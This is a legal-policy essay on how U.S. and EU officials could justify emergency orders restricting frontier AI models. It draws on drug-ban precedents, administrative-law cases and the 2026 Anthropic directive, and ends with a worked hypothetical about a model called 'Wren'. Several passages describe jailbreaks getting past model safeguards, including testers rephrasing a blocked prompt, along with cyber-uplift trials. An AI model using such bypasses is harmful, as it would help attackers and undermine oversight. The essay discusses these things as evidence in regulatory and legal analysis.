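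According to the James Lind Library's *The Trials and Tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program*, phenformin is the only drug the government has removed under this power. Its death rate later served as a comparison in the mid-1980s, when the Health Research Group asked Margaret Heckler, then the Secretary of Health and Human Services, to ban phenylbutazone and a related arthritis drug. Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reports that the FDA estimated 16 deaths per million users from two blood disorders. Heckler compared this estimate with rates that the phenformin decision had treated as acceptable, such as 20 per million for penicillin, and with 60 to 1,000 per million for phenformin. She found no imminent hazard and asked for stronger labels. Her phenformin figures were half those in Corcoran's opinion, but 16 per million is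 below both ranges.

Officials have no such yardstick for AI. Whoever issues the first emergency order against a model could begin to create one by stating the model's estimated risk, even as a wide range. Later officials and developers could then compare the risks of other models with that estimate.

### Deaths that had already happened

The greatest weakness of phenformin as a precedent for AI is that the drug had already killed people. Doctors had seen the cases, and officials were estimating how many more there would be. Most estimates of AI catastrophes are not based on any observed catastrophe.

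The highest estimate of phenformin's death rate was 16 times the lowest, and even the lowest meant several deaths a month. In the invented cyberattack example, the highest estimate was about 3,600 times the lowest, and the lowest was close to zero. Califano could therefore act without deciding which end of his range was right, while an official with the cyberattack estimates would have to decide that first.

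His method would transfer better to smaller harms that investigators can count. Suppose they confirm that criminals used a hosted model in 30 hospital break-ins over six months, and that licensing proceedings against the developer would take another six months. An official could reasonably expect about 30 more break-ins during the proceedings if nothing changed, and could call that harm imminent on the procedural reading. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official would still have to show a material risk that a single attack would be catastrophic, and the 30 earlier break-ins might all have been far smaller.

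## How courts review predictions of harm

The leading American case on how courts judge an agency's reasoning is about car safety. In 1977 the Department of Transportation told carmakers to equip new cars with airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. It expected the rule to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The department's safety agency canceled the requirement in 1981, before it took effect. By then carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly detachable ones. The agency thought that many people would detach them and that it could no longer predict a large benefit.

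The Supreme Court held the cancellation arbitrary in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). All nine justices faulted the agency for never considering a rule that required airbags. Five also rejected its forecast about belts because it hadn't considered that an automatic belt keeps working unless someone detaches it, whereas an ordinary belt must be buckled each time.

### What makes a decision arbitrary

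*State Farm* requires an agency to examine the relevant evidence and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. The table lists the errors the Court described, with invented examples from a finding about an AI model.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| The agency relied on a factor Congress didn't intend | The Secretary of Commerce counts the developer's criticism of the government against it |
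| It ignored an important aspect of the problem | The finding never mentions the model's safeguards |
| Its explanation contradicts its evidence | The finding predicts break-ins to well-defended networks, though the model failed every test with active defenders |
| Its conclusion is too implausible to reflect expertise | The finding predicts mass deaths from a score on a written quiz |

The Court added that an agency can't justify a decision just by reciting "substantial uncertainty". The agency has to explain what the evidence shows and why the remaining uncertainty supports its choice. An official who writes only that tests can't rule out a catastrophe hasn't given that explanation.

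A company can often use *State Farm* to argue that an agency overlooked a milder remedy. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, weakens this argument because it lets the Secretary issue an emergency order even when the developer could fix the problem. But the order must describe any corrective action that could end the danger. If the Secretary ordered a model shut down and the order omitted an obvious fix, such as a filter, the developer could argue that the order violated this requirement.

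Some statutes require courts to apply the substantial-evidence test instead of the arbitrary-and-capricious test. Antonin Scalia, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote in 1984 that the two tests require the same factual support, since a factual finding without substantial evidence is arbitrary. The main difference he saw was that after a formal hearing, the evidence must be in the hearing record, where the other side had a chance to answer it. Under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, the agency only has to have the evidence before it when it decides. Not all courts treat the tests as equally strict. The Fifth Circuit treated the substantial-evidence wording as a reason for closer review when it struck down the foam insulation ban.

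### Predictions at the frontiers of science

Courts defer most to an agency's prediction when nobody can check it yet. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to decide how licensing boards should account for the waste from each new reactor. It told them to assume that permanent storage would release no radioactive material, although no permanent storage site existed. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Court said the Commission was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science", and that a court reviewing such predictions must generally be "at its most deferential".

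The Court deferred partly because the Commission had disclosed the uncertainty and offset the optimistic assumption with a pessimistic one, that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before anyone sealed the site. The Commission also used the optimistic assumption only to help estimate a reactor's environmental effects. An official assessing an AI model could do something similar, for example by assuming that every attacker can get past the safeguards but counting only the attackers police already know about, and stating both choices in the finding.

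*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) strengthens the government's position. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a basin in Utah, after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the board should also have studied the effects of extra drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed, again without dissent, and told judges not to micromanage an agency's factual and predictive choices if they fall within a broad zone of reasonableness.

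A developer would reply that both cases were about how much an agency had to study or write before approving something, and that neither agency was using a forecast to take a product away. That difference shouldn't remove deference altogether, because the arbitrary-and-capricious test also applies to bans, but a court will probably expect a closer link between the forecast and an order that does immediate damage.

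The deference also depends on expertise. The Secretary has a good claim to expertise because the Commerce Department has an AI testing center, CAISI. But the FRONTIER Act only requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who cannot veto the decision. If the department's testers thought a model was safe and the Secretary overruled them without a technical reason, a court would have little expertise to defer to.

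### Computer models that don't fit the facts

In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the D.C. Circuit struck down EPA's classification of MDI, a chemical used to make polyurethane foam, as a high-risk air pollutant. EPA had relied partly on a general computer model of how gases spread from a factory. But MDI is a solid at room temperature, so it doesn't behave like the gas in the model. The court said that an agency may simplify, but that its use of a model is arbitrary if the model "bears no rational relationship to the reality it purports to represent".

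The court also said that the more rigidly an agency applies a general model, the more closely judges will examine its response to a company's specific evidence that the model fits poorly. A cyber range is a general model of this kind. A developer could show that its AI system triggered alarms in the first hour of every attempt, and that the hospitals in the government's threat model have staff who respond to such alarms. The Secretary would then have to explain why the range is still informative, or run a test with defenders. Pointing out that the range is a simulation isn't enough, since every forecast simplifies something.

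### Legal meaning and unanswered objections

Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. If a developer argues that "imminent" requires an attack to be close, and the Secretary thinks a present threat is enough, the court will pick the better reading. It may find the Secretary's view persuasive but doesn't have to accept it. Once the court has settled the meaning, it defers to the Secretary on whether a particular model poses such a threat, because that is mostly a factual prediction.

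The word "material" is harder to divide this way. Whether a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe is material depends on what the word means and on how worried a sensible official should be. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress sometimes uses a flexible word, such as "reasonable", to leave a choice to an agency. Government lawyers would argue that "material" is such a word. The FRONTIER Act doesn't give the Secretary power to define it, so the developer's argument that the court should decide its meaning is stronger. But if the court declined to set a numerical threshold, as the judges did in the lead case, it would still leave much of the choice to the Secretary.

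A second decision from 2024 shows how an agency can lose by failing to answer a question. In *Ohio v. EPA*, EPA had planned to make 23 states reduce pollution that drifts across their borders, with limits based on which controls were cost-effective across the whole group. Other courts then blocked a necessary earlier step for 12 of the states, which produced more than 70% of the emissions. The Supreme Court paused the plan by five votes to four because it thought EPA had probably failed to explain why the same limits made sense for fewer states, although commenters had raised the problem. Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued in dissent that nobody had raised it clearly and that the limits didn't depend on the number of states.

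A developer at a FRONTIER Act hearing should therefore put its main objections in writing. If it argues that attackers would switch to a rival's model, the Secretary has to respond, even if only to say that the rival's model is worse or that the government is investigating it too. An agency doesn't have to answer trivial points, but the Secretary may have only a week between the hearing decision and the end of the provisional order, so a long list of serious objections could be hard to answer in time.

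### The Pentagon's label for Anthropic

Courts applied these rules to an AI company in 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name) use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The department completed the designation on March 3. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a covered system.

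The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California on August 27, found the designation unlawful. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company couldn't reach a model after the department deployed it, and that the department tested each new version. By the end of the case, government lawyers had dropped that theory and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

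The government asked for the deference described in *Baltimore Gas*, but Judge Rita Lin found that "even according maximum deference" there was no articulable basis to suspect sabotage. She also found signs that officials had written the reasons to fit a decision already made. They prepared the memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from the official who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Officials stated that no milder measure would work, but they did not discuss any in those statements. She separately held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech.

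The case is strong authority that an official who announces a result before gathering evidence will struggle to defend it. It is weaker authority on capability tests, because the government's forecast was about a company's motives and the evidence contradicted the technical part of that forecast. A Secretary with test results showing a failed safeguard and a successful attack on a realistic network would be in a much better position to defend a forecast of harm.

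The D.C. Circuit looked less receptive in a parallel case under another supply-chain statute, and refused to pause the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a military conflict. At the argument in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that they suggested AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor might be reason enough. Questions at argument don't decide a case, but these matter because the FRONTIER Act would send every challenge to the federal courts in Washington, D.C.

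### Acting before a hearing

The Constitution's due process clause usually requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a protected interest, but emergencies are an exception. A federal mining law required inspectors to stop a mine immediately if it created an imminent danger to the public. Whether a danger was imminent depended partly on whether a rational person would stay exposed to it for as long as the repair would take. Coal producers in Virginia argued that mine owners were entitled to a hearing first.

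The Supreme Court disagreed in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). The definition was specific enough to limit what inspectors could do, and owners could get a prompt hearing afterward. The government had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and the owner could then go to court. Inspectors' occasional mistakes didn't make the procedure itself unconstitutional.

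The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders resemble the mining orders, since the Secretary can skip notice only by explaining in writing why the danger is too imminent. Review after the order is slower under the bill. The quickest answer it guarantees comes within 14 days, if the developer asks the Secretary to rescind the order, and a hearing decision can take 30 days from the application. The bill's phrase "present or impending" also limits an official less than the mining law's definition did. A developer therefore has a better due process argument than the mine owners had. However, courts also weigh the government's interest, and the possible harm is far greater than at one mine.

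The government can't skip notice just by calling something a matter of national security. On August 18, 2026, the D.C. Circuit decided a challenge by Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. As the US District Court for the Northern District of California explains, the government must first notify the company, disclose the unclassified material and let it respond in writing, unless the government shows a particular need for urgency. Lin applied the same rule to Anthropic. She saw no urgency in the danger that a future model would be poisoned, because the Pentagon controlled when it would install one.

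By the same reasoning, a week's notice could make an order useless if a developer plans to publish a model's weights tonight. But if the danger comes from a model that only vetted staff can use, the government could usually send the test results before issuing the order and ask for a reply by the end of the week.

### Secret test evidence

Some evidence of danger is too sensitive to publish. A report might contain a working way around a safeguard, or reveal how an intelligence agency learned of a planned attack. American courts have allowed the government to rely on classified evidence that the other side never sees, but they usually require it to disclose the rest. President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, and in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014) the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified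 evidence and respond to it. The Ninth Circuit has gone a little further, suggesting that the government prepare an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance see the classified evidence.

The FRONTIER Act appears more favorable to developers. At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied in issuing the order". The bill allows redactions in published orders and a classified annex for Congress, but the hearing clause contains neither exception. Government lawyers would probably argue that Congress wouldn't override the rules on classified information without saying so. The drafters should settle this, perhaps by requiring a summary and access for cleared staff.

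Disclosing a test result to the developer is usually less dangerous than disclosing it to the public, because the developer already has the model. The developer can also check the result faster than anyone else. If government testers used a tool that ordinary users don't have to break into a practice network, the developer's engineers might notice this within hours, but a judge reading a secret file probably never would.

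The disclosure duty also leaves a gap in timing. It covers the evidence behind the provisional order, because the hearing is about that order. If testers finished a new experiment two days after the hearing decision and the Secretary relied on it for the final order, the developer would have no clear right under the bill to see the experiment before the final order took effect. The due process cases give the developer a good argument that it should be allowed to see it.

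### How the FRONTIER Act limits review

The phrase "adequate evidence" also applies only to the hearing on the provisional order. Even if it sets a standard of proof below a preponderance, the bill doesn't attach it to the separate finding required for a final order. A court could uphold a provisional order for 45 days on weak evidence and still expect the Secretary to conclude, before a final order, that an imminent catastrophic risk probably exists.

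Ordinary review of a provisional order has to wait for a final order, so the Secretary can avoid review by letting the provisional order lapse. The constitutional exception covers claims that the section, or the Secretary's structure or authority, "violates the Constitution". That wording fits a developer's claim that the whole procedure is unconstitutional, but it fits less well if the claim is that the Secretary used a valid power to punish the developer's speech. Courts would probably hear the second claim too, because they are reluctant to read a law as closing off constitutional claims entirely.

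The bill also makes it harder to pause a final order during a lawsuit. Normally a judge can pause an order if the challenger will probably win and would suffer lasting damage in the meantime. Under the bill, the court may stay a final order "only if the court determines" that the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, this requires the judge to decide the case before granting temporary relief. Since a final order lasts 90 days, a developer with a valid challenge could lose most of a quarter's sales before the court rules. Courts can still rule after an order expires if the dispute is likely to recur and too short to litigate in time, but such a ruling would mainly help the next developer to face an order.

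### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

In June 2026 the government took two models off the market without using any of these procedures. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable was a restricted version for the public, and Anthropic tightly limited access to Mythos because of its hacking ability, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an export license before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models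 for everyone.

The evidence was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) attributes the government's alarm to a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that someone had also publicly posted a claimed jailbreak on June 10.

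The government's side comes mostly from officials' remarks and from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic gave its side in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

| Question | Government's side | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What did the jailbreak do? | It made a cyber weapon operable | It found a few minor flaws that people already knew about |
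| Did the model add anything? | The danger was grave enough to withdraw it | Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak |
| How good were the safeguards? | Anthropic put sales ahead of safety | Thousands of hours of testing had found no method that worked broadly |
| Did the company get a chance to respond? | Officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused | The letter gave no specifics, and the evidence so far was only verbal |

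Both descriptions of the jailbreak could be partly true. A demonstration on easy flaws shows the least that an attacker could do with the jailbreak. It doesn't show whether the jailbreak would also make Fable find serious unknown flaws and write working attacks, which would justify Sacks's language. Trying it on much harder targets could have tested this, but neither account describes such a test. Anthropic later described the jailbreak somewhat more seriously than it had on the first night, saying, according to ABC News, that it let the researchers discover and potentially exploit vulnerabilities.

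The report mainly addressed the access part of a threat model. It suggested that more people could use abilities the model already had. An official would still need evidence of how much those abilities added to an attack. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is relevant, but it covers only the flaws in the demonstration.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could easily have shown imminence, because the model was already in public use and any danger was therefore present. Showing a material risk of a catastrophe would have been harder. The reported evidence falls far short of showing that risk, though the government may have had stronger results that it kept private.

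### The legal basis for the directive

Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that a particular export needs a license because foreign military intelligence might use the product. Commerce often sends chip companies these private notices, known as "is-informed" letters, but it had never before used one to cut off access to an AI model.

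Cutting off foreigners but not Americans fits neither danger well. If the problem was that anyone could get past the safeguards, an American criminal could do it as easily as a foreigner. The order didn't need to reach a Canadian programmer if its purpose was to stop Chinese or Russian military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. A court applying *State Farm* would ask how the facts led to that remedy. Commerce's best answer would be that foreign agents can pose as customers from friendly countries, which supports a broader ban but doesn't explain why Americans could keep access.

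In the letter, Commerce also assumed that using a model over the internet counts as an export. It had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software generally isn't an export, because the customer never receives the software. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's essay calls Commerce's reading "a considerable stretch", but Rozenshtein thinks the framework is at least plausible, since a model's answers might be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberattack. I expect that theory to work better for particular answers than for every conversation with the model.

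### How export law avoids ordinary review

These objections might not have mattered in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections that let courts set aside arbitrary decisions. A company can't win simply by showing that Commerce ignored evidence, chose an ill-fitting remedy or failed to answer an objection.

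Two kinds of claim remain. A company can argue that the government violated the Constitution, for instance by retaliating against its speech or denying it due process. It can also argue that an agency acted entirely outside its legal powers, but courts rarely accept this. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit rejected such a claim from FedEx, which objected to the Commerce Department's penalties for shipments it hadn't known were illegal. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that a challenger making this claim has to show something close to a violation of a clear statutory prohibition, and that an ordinary misreading of the statute isn't enough.

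Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the directive went beyond the export-control statute. Under ordinary review, the court would have looked for the best reading of "export", and Legion would have had a good chance of winning. But if ordinary review isn't available, the directive might be upheld even if it stretches the word considerably, because the statute doesn't clearly forbid treating access as an export.

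Anthropic itself could have brought a stronger due process claim, since it lost two products within hours and says it received no written evidence. The government would have answered that a live jailbreak was an emergency like the one in *Hodel*, and that the company already knew about the problem. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. If officials explained the jailbreak on that phone call, the company had some notice, though it was much less useful than a report its engineers could test.

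### The end of the directive

On June 26 Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, but Mythos 5 came back only for American organizations that the government had approved. According to Lutnick's withdrawal letter, which The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes from Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity.

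The quoted reasons are promises about future conduct and include no test result showing that the jailbreak no longer worked. EPA had considered a manufacturer's promise too weak to replace an emergency order on the weedkiller DCPA. Commerce may also have had test results, but the public can't tell from the quoted passage whether the danger had ended or the government had become more willing to accept it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have had to state in writing the basis for lifting an order and publish the decision, except for sensitive details.

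If the bill became law and a future Secretary sent the same letter, the developer could sue immediately, arguing that the order bypassed the emergency procedure. The Secretary would reply that the order's stated reason was foreign military intelligence. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, and officials' public remarks about a cyber weapon would be useful evidence.

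The directive lasted 18 days. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last 45 days, so the Secretary could have kept both models offline for just as long and lifted the order before any court had power to review the evidence. Anthropic would have received a written explanation and, if it had asked for a hearing, the information behind the order. But the Secretary would have had up to 30 days to decide the hearing, and so wouldn't have had to rule before the models came back online.

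## One evaluation record tested against four legal standards

Suppose a company offers an AI model called Wren, which runs on its own servers and is open to anyone with a credit card. Its training used more than 10^26 operations. The government has this evidence about it:

- In a trial, 180 IT workers with no hacking experience tried to take over an undefended practice network. Of the 60 who could let Wren run commands, with its safeguards off, 24 succeeded. Of the 60 with only the internet and ordinary software, 6 did. That is a fourfold uplift, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 9.1. Another 60 could ask Wren questions but not let it run commands, and 8 of them succeeded.
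- Government testers found a prompt that gets past Wren's safeguards. The company blocked it, and the next day the testers got through again by rephrasing it.
- Analysts estimate that Wren adds 1.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage, with a range from 0.025% to 60%. Their best guess is that 20 groups a year seriously attempt such an attack, with a range of 5 to 60.
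- Police files suggest that about half of these groups have little hacking skill of their own.

The analysts assumed that Wren makes a real attack four times as likely to succeed because it did so in the trial. That can't be true of a group that already breaks into such networks 80% of the time, since its success rate can rise by a factor of at most 1.25. If half the groups are that skilled, the 1.5 points fall to about 0.8.

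The trial also casts doubt on the top of the range. The 60% figure assumes a 20-fold improvement, more than twice the trial's upper limit. With a 9.1-fold improvement and the other pessimistic inputs unchanged, the figure falls to about 32%.

### A foreseeable and material risk

Nobody could seriously call the risk unforeseeable once testers had got past the safeguards twice. The dispute would be about "material".

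The government would stress the size of the loss and add that, on the analysts' figures, three quarters of the successful attacks by groups with access to Wren would have failed without it. The company would reply that the number of groups is a guess, that IT workers are different from criminal gangs, and that the low end of the range is only one chance in 4,000 a year.

The law doesn't specify how much added risk counts as material, so the official has to set a threshold. Half a percentage point a year is defensible, because it would raise the 2% yearly risk without Wren by a quarter. After the adjustment for skilled groups, Wren adds at least that much risk if 13 or more groups a year make a serious attempt. The analysts' best guess is 20, so the official can conclude that the added risk is probably material. The adjusted estimate would fall short of a threshold of one full point.

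The record therefore narrowly supports this finding, though another official could reasonably refuse to make it. Repeating the trial with experienced hackers would help most, as would better intelligence on how many groups are trying.

### A present or impending catastrophic risk

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce has little more to prove. Wren is already on sale and the testers' method still works, so if the risk is material, it is also present.

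The company would reply that the near-term danger is tiny. The analysts estimate that Wren adds about 0.18 percentage points of risk during a 45-day provisional order and 0.37 points, or about one chance in 270, during a 90-day final order. Few people would call harm with those odds imminent. If a court used the procedural reading from the pesticide cases, the order would fail, because even the analysts' most pessimistic case gives only an 11% chance of harm in 45 days.

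The government has the better argument because the bill's definition requires only the risk to be present, not the damage. The finding would be stronger if the record showed whether criminals have discovered the method and how long a proper repair would take.

### Harm more likely than not

If a statute required a catastrophe to be more likely than not, the government would lose. At 1.5 percentage points a year, it would take about 46 years for the chance of at least one such attack to reach 50%.

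An official would have to believe that the most pessimistic case is probably true to rely on the 60% at the top of the range, which government lawyers could cite, and the trial contradicts that case's assumption about uplift. An official could be 90% sure that Wren adds half a point of risk each year and still be unable to make this finding.

The government would have a stronger case if the statute named a smaller harm, because the same record might well show that Wren will probably help someone break into a company this year. To make the finding for a catastrophe, the official would need evidence of an attack already under way, such as intruders inside a bank's payment system.

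The finding would be far easier to make if a statute required only that a system "could" cause harm. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that "could cause catastrophic harm", according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). If the statute itself said "could", Wren would easily qualify, and so might most leading models.

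### A serious and substantiated concern

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the concern must come from an evaluation that the Commission carries out, itself or through independent experts, under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. The Commission therefore probably couldn't rely on the American trial alone.

The European Commission could get the access it needs to repeat the tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request a model's weights and any access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. But the Commission's experience is limited. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission's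 *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on evaluating models with systemic risk.

The company would say that a range from 0.025% to 60% is conjecture. The Commission could answer that the uplift and the failed safeguard are observations, and that it needs only a substantiated concern, not a reliable forecast. If the Commission's own tests gave similar results and it could show that the danger extended across the Union, it would have enough evidence to request mitigation measures.

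Before then, the AI Act's scientific panel could send the AI Office a formal alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, and the American record would probably be enough.

The 2026 regulation also allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, but only if the Commission finds, at least provisionally, that the provider has broken the AI Act. Evidence of danger alone isn't enough. A provider that doesn't close a known way past its safeguards might be breaching its duty to mitigate systemic risks, and the record is better evidence of that breach than of a coming catastrophe.

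### A finding the agency could defend

There is no finding under the FRONTIER Act to use as a template, and the June directive against Anthropic's models is little help because the government hadn't made it public when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* (2026) examined it.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an order must identify the model, describe "with reasonable particularity" the circumstances that create the risk, set a timeline for compliance and state the criteria for lifting the order. To explain the reasoning behind a finding, an official could borrow the structure of a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues divide into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The official would use this structure to argue that the risk is above a limit, rather than below it as in a safety case.

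For Wren, the Secretary might write:

1. We compared 60 IT workers who could let Wren run commands with 60 who had no AI. They attacked a network that nobody was defending, and Wren's safeguards were off. In the first group 24 succeeded, and in the second 6 did.
2. We infer that Wren helps people with little hacking skill to break into weakly defended networks. Breaking in is a necessary step in the attack we are concerned about, so Wren also makes the whole attack more likely to succeed.
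3. We assume that 20 groups a year seriously attempt such an attack and that a quarter of them can get past Wren's safeguards. We treat an added risk of half a percentage point a year as material, because it would raise the existing risk by a quarter.
4. Our analysts estimated an added risk of 1.5 points a year. We reduce this to 0.8 because skilled groups would gain less. The true figure could be as low as 0.025% or as high as 32%, mainly because we don't know how many groups will try or get access.
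5. If every group were highly skilled, the added risk would be about an eighth of a point and we would not make this finding. Police files suggest that only about half of them are.
6. The company must stop unvetted customers from letting Wren run commands. They may still ask it questions, because people in the trial who could only do that did little better than people without AI. Blocking known prompts would not be enough, since our testers got around such a block within a day.
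7. We will lift the order when outside specialists have made 40 independent attempts to get past the new safeguards and all have failed.

The number of attempts, 40, comes from the threshold. If all 40 fail, the true success rate is probably below 7.5%. If no more than 7.5% of groups get access, the added risk is below half a percentage point even if Wren makes those groups four times as successful. The testers' success rate doesn't directly measure the share of groups that would get access, so the Secretary should explain why it is a reasonable guide to that share.

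Item 5 belongs in the finding, even though a government lawyer may not like showing the company where to attack. The company would raise the point at the hearing anyway, and an answer already in the finding is safer than one that lawyers think of later.

The finding also needs to state what would make it expire. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a developer allows for a stated amount of improvement in its model and must write a new safety case once the model improves by more than that. If the company gave Wren better hacking tools, the 24 successes would no longer reflect what the product on sale can do.

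Buhl and colleagues note that critics say safety cases create false assurance, because good ones are very hard to write and review. The careful structure of a numbered finding could also create false assurance, so judges should look hardest at item 3, where the evidence is thinnest.

### The defective version

From the same record, a hurried official might write:

> Wren makes attackers four times as effective, and its safeguards have failed. An attack could cost billions of dollars. Wren therefore presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the company must withdraw it.

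The "attackers" were IT workers in a trial. The finding gives no reason to think anyone will attempt a billion-dollar attack, and "could" describes how bad the harm might be but not how probable it is. The order also bans the whole model, although the trial found little benefit from asking it questions. The company can't tell what fix would end the order. A court would probably set the order aside, though a better-explained finding on the same evidence might survive.

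Government lawyers could defend it by citing the D.C. Circuit's 2–1 ruling for the Pentagon on September 25, 2026, in the parallel case over Anthropic's supply-chain label (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security functions. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by the technology trade association CCIA, calls the ruling troubling.

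But that case was about whether the Pentagon could refuse to rely on a supplier, and the fear was about what the company might choose to do. The FRONTIER Act requires a finding that a material risk of catastrophe exists now or is impending, and an order under it could take a product away from every customer. A Secretary who wrote only that the department "reasonably feared" an attack would be taking a large legal risk.

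Even Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as wanting a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The defective finding includes two technical facts but doesn't connect either to a catastrophe.

### Changing one fact at a time

The table assumes that the European Commission has repeated the tests and got similar results. Each row after the first changes one fact in the original record.

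| Record | Foreseeable and material risk? | Present or impending? | Catastrophe more likely than not? | Serious and substantiated concern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes, narrowly | Yes, on the bill's definition | No | Yes |
| The company repairs the safeguard | Probably not | No | No | Probably not |
| The company will release the weights in three weeks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An equally capable open model exists | Probably, but disputed | Probably, but disputed | No | Yes, but restricting Wren may be pointless |
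| Investigators trace a $40 million attack to Wren | Yes, more firmly | Yes | No | Yes |

The repair changes three of the four results, but only if someone tests it, because the company's first fix lasted a day. If 40 attempts to get past the new safeguard fail, the Secretary would have to lift the order. In Europe, the company could offer the repair as a commitment during a structured dialogue under Article 93. The Commission could then make the commitment binding and close the matter.

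Releasing the weights would let every group use Wren without safeguards. By the analysts' figures, the added risk would rise from 1.5 to 6 percentage points a year. The finding of a material risk would be much better supported, and the release date would make the risk impending. A better filter would no longer help, so the order would have to postpone the release. A catastrophe still wouldn't be more likely than not in any one year. The cumulative chance would pass 50% after about 12 years if nothing else changed, but defenses and rival models will change long before then.

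If criminals can download an equally capable model, Wren adds nothing to what they already have. The finding could still survive, because the better reading of the FRONTIER Act doesn't count other AI models as public sources. The remedy would be harder to justify. The Secretary would have to explain how restricting Wren protects anyone when the other model can't be recalled, and the Commission would have to explain why the restriction was "necessary and appropriate". The EU's code of practice for these models already compares them to reduce paperwork, but not to excuse a dangerous model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a company need not publish certain summaries for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

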